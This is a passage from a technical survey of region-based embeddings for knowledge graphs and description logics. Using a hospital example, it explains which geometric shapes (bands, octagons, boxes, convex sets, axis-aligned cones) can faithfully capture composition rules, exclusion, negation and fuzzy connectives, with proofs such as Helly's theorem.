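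The same 2018 paper shows that, for any finite model of a knowledge base with *quasi-chained* rules, there are convex regions that satisfy all the rules and assert exactly the facts of that model. A rule is quasi-chained if each of its conditions, read from left to right, shares at most one variable with all the earlier ones combined. The supervision rule qualifies because "x supervises y" and "y treats z" share only y. The other four hospital rules also qualify.

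The construction uses one dimension for each individual, so Ana, Ben and Carl get the vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The region for a relation is the convex hull of its pairs, the smallest convex region that contains them. The only pair in "supervises" is Ana and Ben, so its region is the single point $(1,0,0,0,1,0)$, which is Ana's vector followed by Ben's. If a relation has more pairs, its region also contains weighted averages of them.

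The rules have to hold for these mixtures too. Suppose $y$ is 70% Ben and 30% Dora. Each person has a separate dimension, so no other mixture of people gives the same vector. If $(x,y)$ belongs to "supervises" and $(y,z)$ to "treats", both pairs must therefore contain Ben and Dora in these proportions. We can then join the supervisors and patients, first through Ben and then through Dora. The result $(x,z)$ is a mixture of pairs that already belong to "may read", so the rule holds. This no longer works if two conditions share both variables, because the same pair of mixtures can come from different pairs of people, as happened with the midpoint $(m,m)$ in the example of the two logs.

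Pavlovic and colleagues add that arbitrary convex regions can faithfully capture any set of composition rules, which replace a chain of relations with a single one. But these regions are hard to use in practice, because a general convex region in many dimensions needs exponentially many parameters, and a program that learned them from limited data would tend to overfit.

### Regions made from two-dimensional shapes

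Practical methods use simpler regions. Most of these methods are *coordinate-wise*, meaning they compare each coordinate $x_i$ of one entity only with the matching coordinate $y_i$ of the other. The relation holds if, for every $i$, the point $(x_i,y_i)$ lies in a specified two-dimensional shape.

BoxE instead compares each entity's first vector with the other entity's second vector. In the supervision rule, "supervises" connects x's first vector to y's second, and "treats" connects y's second vector to z's first. The chain therefore constrains the first vectors of x and z. But the region for "may read" constrains x's first vector and z's second, so it cannot contain the composition except in trivial cases, such as when the region for "supervises" is empty and the rule holds because nobody supervises anyone.

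BoxE cannot represent composition rules, but it still scores well on standard benchmarks, as Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert (2024) point out in *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks*. On WN18RR, a common test set of relations between words, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer) is 0.451, compared with 0.223 for TransE. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can represent composition rules.

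ExpressivE returns to coordinate-wise comparison and represents relations with parallelograms. It can capture a composition rule without also capturing its reverse. But the composition of two parallelograms need not be a parallelogram, so checking whether a learned embedding captures a rule takes a lot of computation. It is also unclear which *sets* of composition rules ExpressivE can capture.

Hexagons add limits on each entity's position to a TransE band, which is enough to capture the supervision rule without its reverse. The bands stay at $[1,2]$ for "supervises", $[3,4]$ for "treats" and $[4,6]$ for "may read", but now only people placed between 0 and 10 can supervise or read records. The supervision rule still holds. If a doctor is at −2, a manager at 1.5 and a member of the manager's staff at 3, then the doctor treats the manager, who supervises the staff member. The distance from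 doctor to staff member is 5, which is within the band for "may read", but the doctor is outside the range where reading is allowed, so the embedding no longer captures the reverse rule.

But hexagons cannot represent every set of facts. If Ana and Ben countersign each other's logs, the band of allowed differences for "countersigns" contains both $b-a$ and $a-b$, so it also contains 0. The limits on each coordinate allow Ana in either position, because she appears once in each. The embedding therefore implies that Ana countersigns her own log. Octagons avoid this by also limiting the sum of the two coordinates. If Ana is at 0, Ben is at 1 and the sum must be 1, the mutual pairs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ pass, while $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ fail.

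This difference also affects trained models. In the WN18RR experiments of *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings*, models using hexagons ranked the right answer first in 1.8% of cases, and models using octagons did so in 39.6%. For most relations in that dataset, models without the limit on the sum wrongly ranked the query entity itself first.

### Regular rules, with octagons and MuRE

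Another advantage of octagons is that the intersection or composition of two octagons is also an octagon. The same paper uses this to prove a theorem about sets of rules. A composition rule is *regular* if no relation appears in it twice. If every composition rule that follows from a given set is either regular or merely states that a relation implies itself, then some octagon embedding captures all of these rules and no other composition rules. The hospital's supervision and logging rules satisfy this condition (a rule with one relation on each side counts as a composition rule of length one).

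The condition applies to every rule that can be derived from the set, so a set of regular rules can still fail it. From $r_1\circ r_2\sqsubseteq r_3$ and $r_3\circ r_4\sqsubseteq r_1$ we can derive $r_1\circ r_2\circ r_4\sqsubseteq r_1$, where $r_1$ appears twice. When relations repeat, there may be no octagon embedding that captures only the given rules and their consequences. For example, suppose that in the hospital your supervisor's supervisor oversees you, and whoever oversees your overseer governs you. Every octagon embedding that captures these two rules also captures some composition rule that doesn't follow from them. Rules that forbid combinations of relations add another limit. The paper gives a consistent set of inclusion, intersection and exclusion rules that neither BoxE nor any convex coordinate-wise model can capture without also capturing an extra inclusion, which refutes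 a claim in the original BoxE paper.

MuRE achieves the result for regular rules with three numbers per coordinate, whereas octagons need eight. It multiplies one entity's coordinate by a scale factor, so the order in which relations are composed matters. For example, if "supervises" means $2y-x=1$ and "treats" means $y-x=3$, then supervising and then treating gives $2z-x=7$, while treating and then supervising gives $2z-x=4$.

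If coordinates are unbounded, though, the fault of TransE can return. Suppose "supervises" and "treats" each imply "is responsible for", and so does supervising followed by treating. One unbounded band can lie inside another only if they have the same scale factor $s$, so all three relations share $s$. The chain has the factor $s^2$, so $s^2=s$. If $s=1$, the bands are ordinary TransE bands, and if $s=0$, they constrain only the first entity. In both cases, treating followed by supervising also implies "is responsible for". Charpenay and Schockaert avoid this by confining entities to a bounded box, which cuts off the parts of a band that would otherwise lie outside the other band. Their construction needs very small constants, which they say would be hard to learn in practice.

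They also tested learning on artificial data, generated so that every test fact followed from the training facts by one composition rule. A model that used only translations ranked the right answer first in 1.5% of cases, compared with about 25% for MuRE and 31% for the best variant. The scale factor helps, but training may not find suitable parameters even when they exist.

### The limit on convex coordinate-wise models

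Perhaps some other convex shape could handle repeated relations. In 2026, Charpenay and Schockaert ruled this out in *Faithful Relational Reasoning with Region-based Embeddings*. Schockaert presents the counterexample, which uses seven rules about four relations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1 &\sqsubseteq r_2 & \qquad r_1\circ r_1\circ r_1 &\sqsubseteq r_2\\
r_1\circ r_1 &\sqsubseteq r_3 & r_1\circ r_1\circ r_1 &\sqsubseteq r_3\\
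r_1 &\sqsubseteq r_4 & r_2\circ r_2 &\sqsubseteq r_4\\
& & r_3\circ r_3 &\sqsubseteq r_4
\end{aligned}
$$

To see what follows, count steps of $r_1$. One or three steps give $r_2$, and two or three steps give $r_3$. One step gives $r_4$ directly. Two uses of $r_2$ also give $r_4$, and they add up to 2, 4 or 6 steps. Two uses of $r_3$ add up to 4, 5 or 6. So 1, 2, 4, 5 or 6 steps of $r_1$ lead to $r_4$, but 3 steps do not. Any embedding that captures the seven rules with convex coordinate-wise regions nevertheless captures

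$$r_1\circ r_1\circ r_1 \sqsubseteq r_4.$$

A chain of three steps, from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ to $w$, shows why. In one coordinate, the four entities are four numbers. The shape for $r_2$ contains the single steps $(x,y)$ and $(z,w)$, and also $(x,w)$, which is three steps. Because the shape is convex, it contains the line segment from $(x,y)$ to $(x,w)$, which includes $(x,b)$ for every $b$ between $y$ and $w$. It also contains the segment from $(x,w)$ to $(z,w)$, which includes $(b,w)$ for every $b$ between $x$ and $z$. If some number $b$ lies in both ranges, two steps of $r_2$ lead from $x$ through $b$ to $w$, and the rules then put $(x,w)$ in the shape for $r_4$.

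The shape for $r_3$ contains $(x,z)$, $(y,w)$ and $(x,w)$. The same reasoning gives a route through any $b$ that lies both between $x$ and $y$ and between $z$ and $w$.

At least one of these routes always exists, because at most one of the three ways to divide four numbers into pairs gives separate ranges. The ranges are separate only if one pair lies entirely below the other. If $x,y,z,w$ are 0, 1, 2, 3, the route through $r_2$ works with $b=1.5$. If $y$ and $z$ swap values, that route fails because the ranges 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 don't meet. The route through $r_3$ then works with the same $b$.

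One coordinate may need the route through $r_2$ and another the route through $r_3$, so there may be no single entity that connects $x$ to $w$ in all coordinates at once. A coordinate-wise model cannot take this into account, because it checks each coordinate separately. It finds $(x,w)$ in the shape for $r_4$ every time and asserts the relation. (The argument assumes that the regions allow some chain of two $r_2$ steps and some chain of two $r_3$ steps. If they allow neither or only one, the embedding forbids a chain that the seven rules permit, which is also unfaithful.)

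The result applies to TransE bands, hexagons, octagons, parallelograms and MuRE. Choosing a different convex shape or adding any number of coordinates doesn't avoid the limitation. The result is consistent with the positive result for arbitrary convex regions, because those regions can make one coordinate depend on another. The experiments in the same 2026 paper also show that current methods perform below the theoretical upper bound for models of this kind, so this limitation isn't the only obstacle at present.

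### Three ways around the limit

A model can avoid the impossibility result by giving up convexity, by comparing different coordinates, or by using separate regions for input and output. For any set of composition rules, each approach can be exact up to a number of inference steps $m$ chosen in advance. For example, each application of the rule "if x outranks y and y supervises z, then x outranks z" extends the chain by one link. If Ana outranks Ben and a chain of supervision runs down from Ben, an encoding that is exact for three steps gives the right answer for people up to four links below Ana, but may be wrong for anyone further down.

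Without convexity, each coordinate can use a union of lines instead of a single solid shape. The line segments in the argument above no longer have to lie inside the regions, so the unwanted routes need not exist. But convexity protects against overfitting when data are scarce. Schockaert warns more generally that theoretical constructions in this field tend to need unrealistically many dimensions, and that in some of them a tiny change in a coordinate can have a large effect.

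RESHUFFLE, the model of Pavlovic and colleagues, keeps convex regions but compares different coordinates. A relation specifies a set $I_r$ of coordinates for the second entity and a map $\sigma_r$ that pairs each of them with a coordinate of the first. It holds when

$$x_{\sigma_r(i)} \le y_i \quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } I_r.$$

For example, let "x supervises y" mean $x_2\le y_3$, "y treats z" mean $y_3\le z_1$ and $y_3\le z_2$, and "x may read z's record" mean $x_2\le z_1$. If x supervises y and y treats z, then $x_2\le y_3\le z_1$, so x may read z's record, as the supervision rule requires. If instead x treats y and y supervises z, we get only $x_3\le y_2\le z_3$. This doesn't imply $x_2\le z_1$, so the embedding doesn't capture the unwanted reverse rule.

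A graph neural network, which passes vectors along the links of a graph, computes the entity vectors. It starts with random values and repeatedly applies

$$y \leftarrow \max\bigl(y,\; A_r x\bigr)$$

for every recorded fact "x is r-related to y". The matrix $A_r$ moves the coordinates of $x$ into the positions that the relation compares, and the maximum raises any coordinate of $y$ that is too low. The process stops changing after finitely many rounds, when all recorded facts hold. Some unwanted facts may also hold by chance because of the random start. Adding dimensions makes the probability of this as small as one likes, and it doesn't increase the number of parameters per relation.

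RESHUFFLE is exact for any number of steps on all sets of rules without circular dependencies, and on some circular ones. The outranking rule is circular but can be captured exactly because "supervises", the relation that extends the chain, is never the conclusion of a rule. By contrast, applying $r_1\circ r_2\circ r_1\sqsubseteq r_2$ repeatedly allows any number of $r_1$ steps before $r_2$, provided that the same number follows. The construction of Pavlovic and colleagues resembles a finite-state machine, which cannot keep an unlimited count, so it handles this rule only up to a fixed number of steps. The basic model also cannot represent mutually exclusive relations, although they suggest adding constants to the inequalities for this purpose.

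RESHUFFLE was tested on twelve datasets in which the test entities were all new, so models had to rely on regularities among the relations. The task was to rank the right answer in the top ten against 50 random alternatives. RESHUFFLE beat Neural-LP and DRUM, two systems that learn rules by gradient descent, on eleven of the twelve datasets. NBFNet, a graph neural network without comparable guarantees about rules, beat RESHUFFLE on all twelve, but it has to run again for every query. RESHUFFLE computes its entity vectors once and can then check any fact directly.

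The remaining approach keeps convex, coordinate-wise regions but gives each relation two of them. An *encoder* region constrains the entity vectors so that the recorded facts hold, and a *decoder* region determines which facts the readout returns. In the seven-rule example, the shape for $r_2$ had to contain the three-step pair $(x,w)$ as a conclusion and then supply the conditions for $r_4$. With separate regions, a pair can belong to the decoder region for $r_2$ without belonging to its encoder region, so that argument no longer applies. However, checking whether one region lies inside another in a single arrangement no longer shows which rules the model follows. A fact that the readout returns also doesn't automatically become a premise for further conclusions, whereas in the logic it would.

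## Choosing regions for concepts

Three of the hospital's five rules concern only classes: every nurse is staff, nobody is both staff and visitor, and nobody is prescriber, dispenser and auditor at once. An embedding can represent these rules in any number of dimensions, just as the intervals for Staff, Nurse and Visitor did on the number line. It places one region inside another to represent inclusion and keeps regions separate to represent exclusion. The conjunction of two classes (which description logicians call *concepts*), such as "prescriber and dispenser", is the overlap of their regions.

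An existential restriction such as ∃treats.Child takes one more step. Write $\eta(C)$ for the region of a class $C$ and $\eta(r)$ for the set of pairs that belong to a relation $r$. Then

$$\eta(\exists r.C)=\{x : \text{some } y\in\eta(C) \text{ has } (x,y)\in\eta(r)\}.$$

On a number line, let Child be the interval from 20 to 22, and let "x treats y" mean, as before, that y lies 10 to 12 units to the right of x. The points that have some child 10 to 12 units to their right are those from 8 to 12, so that interval is the region for ∃treats.Child. It is the interval for Child, moved left and stretched.

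### Operations that keep the shape

A program stores a region as a few numbers, such as a centre and a radius, so it can store the result of an operation only if that result is a region of the same kind. Xiong, Nayyeri and colleagues (2023) explain in *Geometric Relational Embeddings* that, by this measure, balls suit inclusion, boxes add conjunction, and cones add a form of negation.

| Shape | Overlap of two has the same shape | Union has the same shape | Complement has the same shape |
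|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | no | no | no |
| Boxes with sides parallel to the axes | yes | no | no |
| Convex sets | yes | no | no |
| Convex cones | yes | no, but the smallest cone around both does | no, but a substitute, the polar cone, does |
| Sectors of the plane, narrow or wide | not always | not always | yes, apart from the boundary |

Balls cannot always represent a concept defined as the overlap of two others. Suppose a hospital defines a charge nurse as someone who is both a nurse and a manager. If the balls for nurses and managers partly overlap, the overlap is shaped like a lens, so no ball can match it exactly. The ball for charge nurses can equal the overlap only if one of the other two balls lies inside the other, which makes every nurse a manager or every manager a nurse.

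Convex sets also stay convex under projection. Existential restrictions need this because they involve taking the pairs in $\eta(r)$ whose second member lies in $\eta(C)$ and dropping the second member. The sectors in the last row come from *ConE* (2021), a method for answering queries that contain "not". Its sectors can be wider than a half-plane, so they need not be convex, and two wide sectors can overlap in two separate pieces.

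### Boxes and the three-job rule

Boxes look like the best compromise, but they cannot represent the rule about prescribers, dispensers and auditors. To see why, start with intervals $[l_1,u_1],\dots,[l_k,u_k]$ on a line. Two of them overlap exactly when each one begins before the other ends. If every two overlap, then $l_i\le u_j$ for all $i$ and $j$, and in particular

$$\max_i l_i \;\le\; \min_j u_j .$$

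Any number between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound lies in all the intervals. If Prescriber runs from 1 to 5, Dispenser from 3 to 8 and Auditor from 4 to 10, every number from 4 to 5 belongs to all three.

A box is a product of intervals, one for each coordinate, and two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap in every coordinate. If every two boxes overlap, then in each coordinate all the intervals share a number, and these numbers together form a point that lies in every box. Mathematicians call this *Helly's property*. It holds in any number of dimensions, so adding coordinates cannot make every two boxes overlap without all of them sharing a point.

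Suppose that Ana prescribes and dispenses, Ben dispenses and audits, and Dora prescribes and audits. The hospital allows all of this. Every two boxes then overlap, so all three share a point, and we cannot use the readout to assert that nobody does all three jobs.

Leemhuis and Kutz (2025), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Base Embeddings*, turned this observation into a theorem about ELHO(∘) with bottom ($\bot$), one of the EL logics that can express all five hospital rules. It also allows classes with a single named member. They made the following assumptions:

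- individuals are points and classes are boxes;
- conjunction is overlap, inclusion is containment and $\bot$ is the empty set;
- a relation can be any set of pairs, provided that ∃r.C is a box whenever C is one.

Every embedding of this kind is an interpretation in the standard logical sense, so it satisfies everything that follows from the rules it satisfies and cannot satisfy an inconsistent knowledge base. But some consistent knowledge bases have no such embedding in any number of dimensions. The example about the three jobs is one of these. It involves no relations, so the limit applies to any logic with conjunction, exclusion and facts about individuals, however a method represents relations.

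The pattern is easy to find elsewhere. Three drugs can be safe in any pair but dangerous when all three are combined. There are aquatic mammals, flying mammals, and aquatic animals that more or less fly (flying fish), but no flying aquatic mammals.

### Knowledge bases that escape

Some knowledge bases avoid the problem. Leemhuis and Kutz call a knowledge base *Helly-satisfiable* if it has at least one model in which any three classes that overlap in pairs also have a member common to all three. This must hold for every class the language can define, including those without a name. A knowledge base with no exclusion rules is always Helly-satisfiable. SNOMED, a large clinical vocabulary, has no such rules, although Leemhuis and Kutz suspect that developers often leave them out through neglect.

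A first test is to look for three classes that overlap in pairs according to the recorded facts, add an invented person who belongs to all three, and repeat until nothing changes. If the result contradicts the rules, no box embedding exists. However, the test can miss people the knowledge base implies but does not name. Suppose the hospital's only records are Ana's two jobs, Ben's two jobs, and the fact that Dora is now a trainee. A rule requires every trainee to report to someone who both prescribes and audits. Dora's unnamed boss therefore provides the third pairwise overlap, which no recorded person does. To cover such cases, the full procedure also invents a named individual for every class that must have a member. Leemhuis and Kutz prove that this procedure always ends and that the knowledge base is Helly-satisfiable exactly if the result is consistent. Whether every Helly-satisfiable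 knowledge base has a box embedding is still open.

With no facts about individuals, the three-job rule does have a box embedding, because we can separate two of the boxes. But the readout then includes a statement that the rule doesn't imply, such as that no prescriber dispenses. Every box embedding of this rule has to separate at least one pair of boxes, so none is strongly faithful.

### Helly's theorem for convex regions

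General convex regions can represent the three-job rule if the space has enough dimensions. For example, the three sides of a triangle can be the regions for the three jobs. Each pair of sides meets at a corner, so Ana, Ben and Dora can each have their own corner, and no point lies on all three sides.

This is impossible on a number line, because one of the three people must lie between the other two. If that person is Ben, convexity makes him a prescriber, since Ana and Dora both prescribe, in addition to dispensing and auditing. The same problem arises whoever is in the middle, because the outer two always share the job that the middle person lacks.

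The same difficulty arises in a plane with four jobs if a person may hold any three of them but not all four. Suppose there is one person for each set of three jobs. If one of these four people lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the other three all hold the job that person lacks, so its convex region must include that person too. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral. The two people at the ends of each diagonal share two jobs, a different two for each diagonal, so the point where the diagonals cross belongs to all four regions.

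Eduard Helly's theorem of 1923 covers the general case. Take finitely many convex sets in $d$ dimensions, at least $d+1$ of them. If every $d+1$ of the sets have a point in common, then all of them do. Now suppose that $k$ classes are compatible whenever one leaves out any one of them, but not all together. If $d\le k-2$, then $d+1\le k-1$, so every $d+1$ of the regions share a point. By the theorem all $k$ regions then share one, which the rule forbids. The embedding therefore needs

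$$d\;\ge\;k-1 .$$

This number is also enough for the rule itself. The four faces of a tetrahedron can represent four classes, and the faces of its higher-dimensional counterparts can represent more. For example, a warning that applies to a full set of twenty drugs but to no smaller selection from it requires 19 dimensions with convex regions and cannot be represented with boxes.

### Reading emptiness from the people present

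Perhaps the rule doesn't require the region shared by all three jobs to be empty. The readout could return "nobody does all three jobs" whenever no recorded person lies in that region. In a plane, let Prescriber be $[-1,2]\times[0,1]$, Dispenser $[0,2]\times[0,2]$ and Auditor $[-1,1]\times[0,2]$. If Ana is at $(1.5,\,0.5)$, Ben at $(0.5,\,1.5)$ and Dora at $(-0.5,\,0.5)$, then each of them lies in exactly two boxes, and nobody lies in the unit square that all three boxes share.

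For a fixed list of staff, this readout gives the right answer about the rule. But if training puts a new employee at $(0.5,\,0.5)$, that employee has all three jobs, and the rule no longer holds under this readout. The embedding has captured only a fact about three people, not the rule itself. Leemhuis and Kutz define faithfulness for named individuals only, but note that unnamed ones would matter once new instances land in an unpopulated part of the space.

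The readout also gives conclusions that don't follow from the rules. None of these three people is a visitor, so by the same reasoning the hospital has no visitors. To prevent such errors, we would have to add an invented person for every combination the rules permit. The readout could then be exact, but it would depend only on the list of people and not on the shape of the boxes. Several of the constructions below begin with such a list and then require regions that match it everywhere, including at points where nobody has been placed.

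### ELH with convex regions

ELH is basic EL plus inclusions between relations. In *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings*, Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2023) study a version in which no rule can forbid anything, so Helly's property causes no problems. They start from a *canonical model*, a single situation in which exactly the entailed statements hold. Many of its members are invented, such as a nurse who has only the properties that follow from being a nurse.

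If regions need not be convex, one dimension is enough. Each member of the canonical model gets its own piece of the number line, and a class is the union of its members' pieces. These pieces can be scattered, so any pattern of membership is possible, even with infinitely many members. But neighbours on the line may have nothing in common, so the geometry gives no more information than a list of each class's members.

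One dimension is not enough for convex regions. Suppose Ana is a nurse, a trainer and a first-aider, and we know only that Ben is a nurse, Carl a trainer and Dora a first-aider. Two of these three must lie on the same side of Ana. If they are Ben and Dora, and Ben is nearer to Ana, then the interval for first-aiders runs from Ana to Dora and contains Ben. The readout therefore includes Ben among the first-aiders, which does not follow from what we know.

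To build convex regions, Lacerda and colleagues use vectors of zeros and ones. Each vector has a coordinate for every named individual, every class, and every pair of a relation and a member of the canonical model. If Ana supervises Ben, her vector has a 1 in her own coordinate, in the coordinate of every class she belongs to, and in the coordinate for "supervises Ben". The region for a class is the convex hull of its members' vectors, and the region for a relation is the convex hull of its pairs' vectors.

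Taking the hull adds infinitely many points, but it does not change which rules hold. Suppose a point lies in the hulls for both Nurse and Manager. Its Manager coordinate is 1, because every manager has a 1 there. The point is also an average of nurses, and an average of zeros and ones equals 1 only if every number in it is 1. So all the nurses in the average are also managers, and the point lies in every hull that contains all the nurse-managers. The hull also adds no new individuals, because individuals are corners of a cube, and no corner is an average of other corners.

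With $p$ individuals, $c$ classes, $r$ relations and $m$ members of the canonical model, the construction uses

$$p+c+r\,m$$

dimensions. For a vocabulary as small as the hospital's (three people, six classes and five relations), the definition gives $m=81$ and therefore 414 dimensions. This is the cost of one construction, and fewer dimensions may suffice. The proof also requires rules in a standard short form, because the canonical model may otherwise be infinite.

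### DL-Lite with boxes

DL-Lite is a family of description logics for querying large databases. The version in *BoxLitE* (Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) can state that two classes exclude each other, but it doesn't allow "and" on the left of a rule. It can therefore express the rule about staff and visitors but not the one about the three jobs, and boxes are adequate for this version of DL-Lite.

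The method gives each individual a position and a second vector, called a bump, that shifts the positions of the individuals it is related to. Each relation has three boxes, one for the shifted position of the first individual, one for that of the second, and one for both bumps. Each class also has a *complement box* for individuals that definitely do not belong to it. If all positions lie between $-s$ and $s$, a class with the interval $[L,U]$ in some coordinate has the complement interval $[-s-L,\;s-U]$. With $s=4$, a class from −4 to 0 has a complement from 0 to 4, and a small margin keeps the two apart. If an individual is in neither box, its membership in the class is unknown.

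Lourenço and colleagues prove that every consistent knowledge base in this logic has a weakly faithful embedding that also satisfies everything the knowledge base entails. The embedding in their proof is strongly faithful and uses $c+r(2+p+2r)$ dimensions, or 81 for a vocabulary the size of the hospital's.

Training is also unusual in being a *convex optimization problem*, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The rules become linear inequalities. "Every nurse is staff" means that, in every dimension, the lower corner of Staff is at or below that of Nurse, and its upper corner is at or above. The conditions for exclusion rules are also linear. Every embedding that meets the constraints satisfies all the general rules, even if the solver stops early.

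With conjunction, the permitted settings would no longer form a convex set. For the overlap of two intervals to lie inside a third, the smaller of the first two upper bounds must not exceed the third interval's upper bound. If that bound is 4, upper bounds of 1 and 9 satisfy the condition, and so do 9 and 1, but their average, 5 and 5, does not.

The guarantee for facts is weaker than the one for rules. The theorem guarantees a solution that fits all the facts only when the training objective has no penalty terms, but accurate prediction depends on those terms. In tests on family relationships, dropping the penalty on the size of class and relation boxes cut the mean reciprocal rank from 0.720 to 0.249 on the smallest dataset. Even with all the penalties, BoxLitE ranked the right answer first in only 54.5% of cases on that dataset and 24.9% on the largest, although every test fact followed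 logically from the data and rules. It still did better than RotatE and ComplEx on all four datasets, but BoxE beat it on three. All three of these other methods were given the facts but not the rules.

### ALC with cones

ALC has full negation, which ordinary convex regions cannot supply. Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter, in *Cone Semantics for Logics with Negation* (2020), use *axis-aligned cones*, which are products of the form

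$$X_1\times\dots\times X_n,\qquad X_i\in\{\mathbb R,\ \mathbb R_+,\ \mathbb R_-,\ \{0\}\}.$$

Here $\mathbb R_+$ and $\mathbb R_-$ are the non-negative and non-positive numbers. Negating a class swaps $\mathbb R_+$ with $\mathbb R_-$ and $\mathbb R$ with $\{0\}$ in every coordinate, which gives the polar cone. The contradiction $\bot$ is the origin, which no individual may occupy. Two classes therefore exclude each other when their cones share only the origin.

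These cones are boxes without outer limits, and Helly's property still holds for them, but it no longer matters because the common point can be the origin. Four dimensions are enough for the three-job rule:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Prescriber} &= \mathbb R\times\{0\}\times\mathbb R_+\times\{0\}\\
\text{Dispenser} &= \mathbb R_+\times\mathbb R\times\{0\}\times\{0\}\\
\text{Auditor} &= \{0\}\times\mathbb R_+\times\mathbb R\times\{0\}
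\end{aligned}
$$

Prescriber and Dispenser share the positive half of the first axis, so Ana can go there. The other two pairs share the positive halves of the second and third axes. The origin is the only point in all three cones. Unlike the readout based on recorded people, this arrangement leaves no point where a new employee could break the rule.

Each half-axis stands for one permitted combination of jobs. Someone who only prescribes, for example, belongs on the negative half of the first axis. Someone known to prescribe, but whose other jobs are unknown, would need both halves of that axis. A coordinate cannot be both positive and negative, so the readout will include something about her that isn't known. Giving each permitted combination its own dimension solves this problem. The hospital's three class rules permit 28 combinations of its six classes, so 28 dimensions suffice. With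 $c$ classes and no rules, the number is $2^c$.

For ALC without relations, cones can thus be strongly faithful. For ALC with relations, *Embedding Ontologies in the Description Logic ALC by Axis-Aligned Cones* (Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter, 2023) proves that a knowledge base is consistent if and only if it has a cone model. Strong faithfulness is harder to achieve with relations, and according to Leemhuis and Kutz the known construction needs infinitely many dimensions. This is because "treats somebody", "treats somebody who treats somebody" and so on are infinitely many different classes, while $n$ dimensions provide only $4^n$ axis-aligned cones.

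The cones have to stay aligned with the axes because ALC obeys the distributive law, by which "C and (A or B)" means the same as "(C and A) or (C and B)". Tilted cones can violate this law. If a narrow cone C lies between A and B in a plane, the smallest convex cone around A and B contains C, although C meets neither of them except at the origin. *Orthologics for Cones* (2020) develops the weaker logic that such cones obey. Leemhuis and Kutz also point out that axis-aligned cones are too restricted to represent how similar two concepts are.

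The last column of the table below applies to three people, six classes and five relations. The row for ALC without relations also assumes the hospital's class rules.

| Logic | Region | Property proved | Dimensions | Hospital-sized example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELHO(∘) with $\bot$ | boxes | sound, but not complete | no number suffices for some knowledge bases | none if Ana, Ben and Dora hold two jobs each |
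| ELH | any regions | strongly faithful | 1 | 1 |
| ELH in standard form | convex | strongly faithful | $p+c+rm$ suffice | 414 |
| DL-Lite | boxes with complement boxes | weakly faithful, with a strongly faithful construction | $c+r(2+p+2r)$ suffice | 81 |
| ALC without relations | axis-aligned cones | strongly faithful | one per permitted combination of classes suffices | 28 |
| ALC | axis-aligned cones | sound and complete | infinite for strong faithfulness | infinite for strong faithfulness |

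## Representing negation, disjunction and incomplete knowledge

Axis-aligned cones handle negation by jumping from one half of an axis to the other. Neural networks, however, mostly compute continuous functions, for which a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Continuous negation causes problems even on a number line.

### A statement that equals its own negation

Suppose truth values range from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and negation is a continuous function $N$ from this interval to itself, with $N(0)=1$ and $N(1)=0$. The difference $N(x)-x$ is 1 at $x=0$ and −1 at $x=1$. Because the difference is continuous, it must be zero at some value $h$, where $N(h)=h$. The usual choice, $N(x)=1-x$, gives $h=0.5$.

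In Boolean logic, no value can be its own negation. Suppose p and "not p" both had the value $h$. Then "p and not p" would have the same value as "p and p", which is $h$. But "p and not p" is a contradiction and must have the value 0, so $h$ would be 0, and the negation of 0 is 1.

If every vector in a solid cube stands for a statement and negation is a continuous map from the cube to itself, then some statement has the same vector as its negation. This is true in any finite number of dimensions, because Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every such map leaves at least one point where it was.

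Many embedding methods scale all vectors to length 1, which puts them on the surface of a ball. Negation can then send each vector to the opposite one, so no vector is its own negation. But "and" cannot be continuous on this surface. If it were, moving a vector $t$ along the surface from "always true" to "always false" would move "x and t" continuously from $x$ to "always false", for every $x$ at once. This would shrink the whole surface to a point without tearing it or moving any point off it, which topologists have proved impossible.

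Not every vector has to stand for a statement. If we use only the corners of the cube as codes, each coordinate is 0 or 1, and $1-x$, the minimum and the maximum, applied coordinate by coordinate, obey every Boolean law. The centre of the cube still equals its own negation, but it doesn't encode a statement.

Continuity doesn't rule out exact encoding, but it does create a problem for vectors that land near a code point instead of on it. Suppose a readout rounds at 0.5 and seven true statements each have the value 0.9. If "and" is the minimum, their conjunction is also 0.9, but if "and" is multiplication, it is $0.9^7\approx 0.48$, which rounds to false. A network that multiplies therefore has to keep pushing its values back to 0 or 1.

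### What fuzzy connectives give up

Fuzzy logic treats values between 0 and 1 as degrees of truth, but gives up some Boolean laws. The table shows three standard versions, all with $1-x$ as negation. Where a law fails, the table gives the value of the expression at $x=0.5$.

| Connectives | "x and y" | "x or y" | "x and x" equals x | "x or not x" equals 1 | "And" distributes over "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
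| Minimum | $\min(x,y)$ | $\max(x,y)$ | yes | no, 0.5 | yes |
| Product | $xy$ | $x+y-xy$ | no, 0.25 | no, 0.75 | no |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0,\,x+y-1)$ | $\min(1,\,x+y)$ | no, 0 | yes | no |

No continuous choice of logical operations can keep every law of classical logic. Some value $h$ equals its own negation, so "h or not h" is the same as "h or h". This equals $h$ if repeating a statement changes nothing, and 1 if the law of excluded middle holds. The two laws conflict because $h$ cannot be 1, whose negation is 0.

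Ordinary embeddings of text and images do worse than any of these, because they barely reflect the word "not". In *NSFL*, Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026) report that BLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in a common space, gives one image a similarity of 0.27 to "dog and giraffe" and 0.26 to "dog but not giraffe".

Their remedy leaves the vectors alone and corrects the similarity scores. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be an item's similarity to each concept alone, and $S_{AB}$ its similarity to a query that joins the two. The basic formulas are

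$$S_{A\wedge B}=2S_{AB}-\max(S_A,S_B),\qquad S_{A\wedge\neg B}=2S_A-S_{AB}.$$

The image scores 0.35 for "dog" and 0.20 for "giraffe", so the formulas give 0.19 for "dog and giraffe" and 0.43 for "dog but not giraffe". (The full method weakens the second correction when an item matches B poorly, and it makes exceptions for some extreme scores.)

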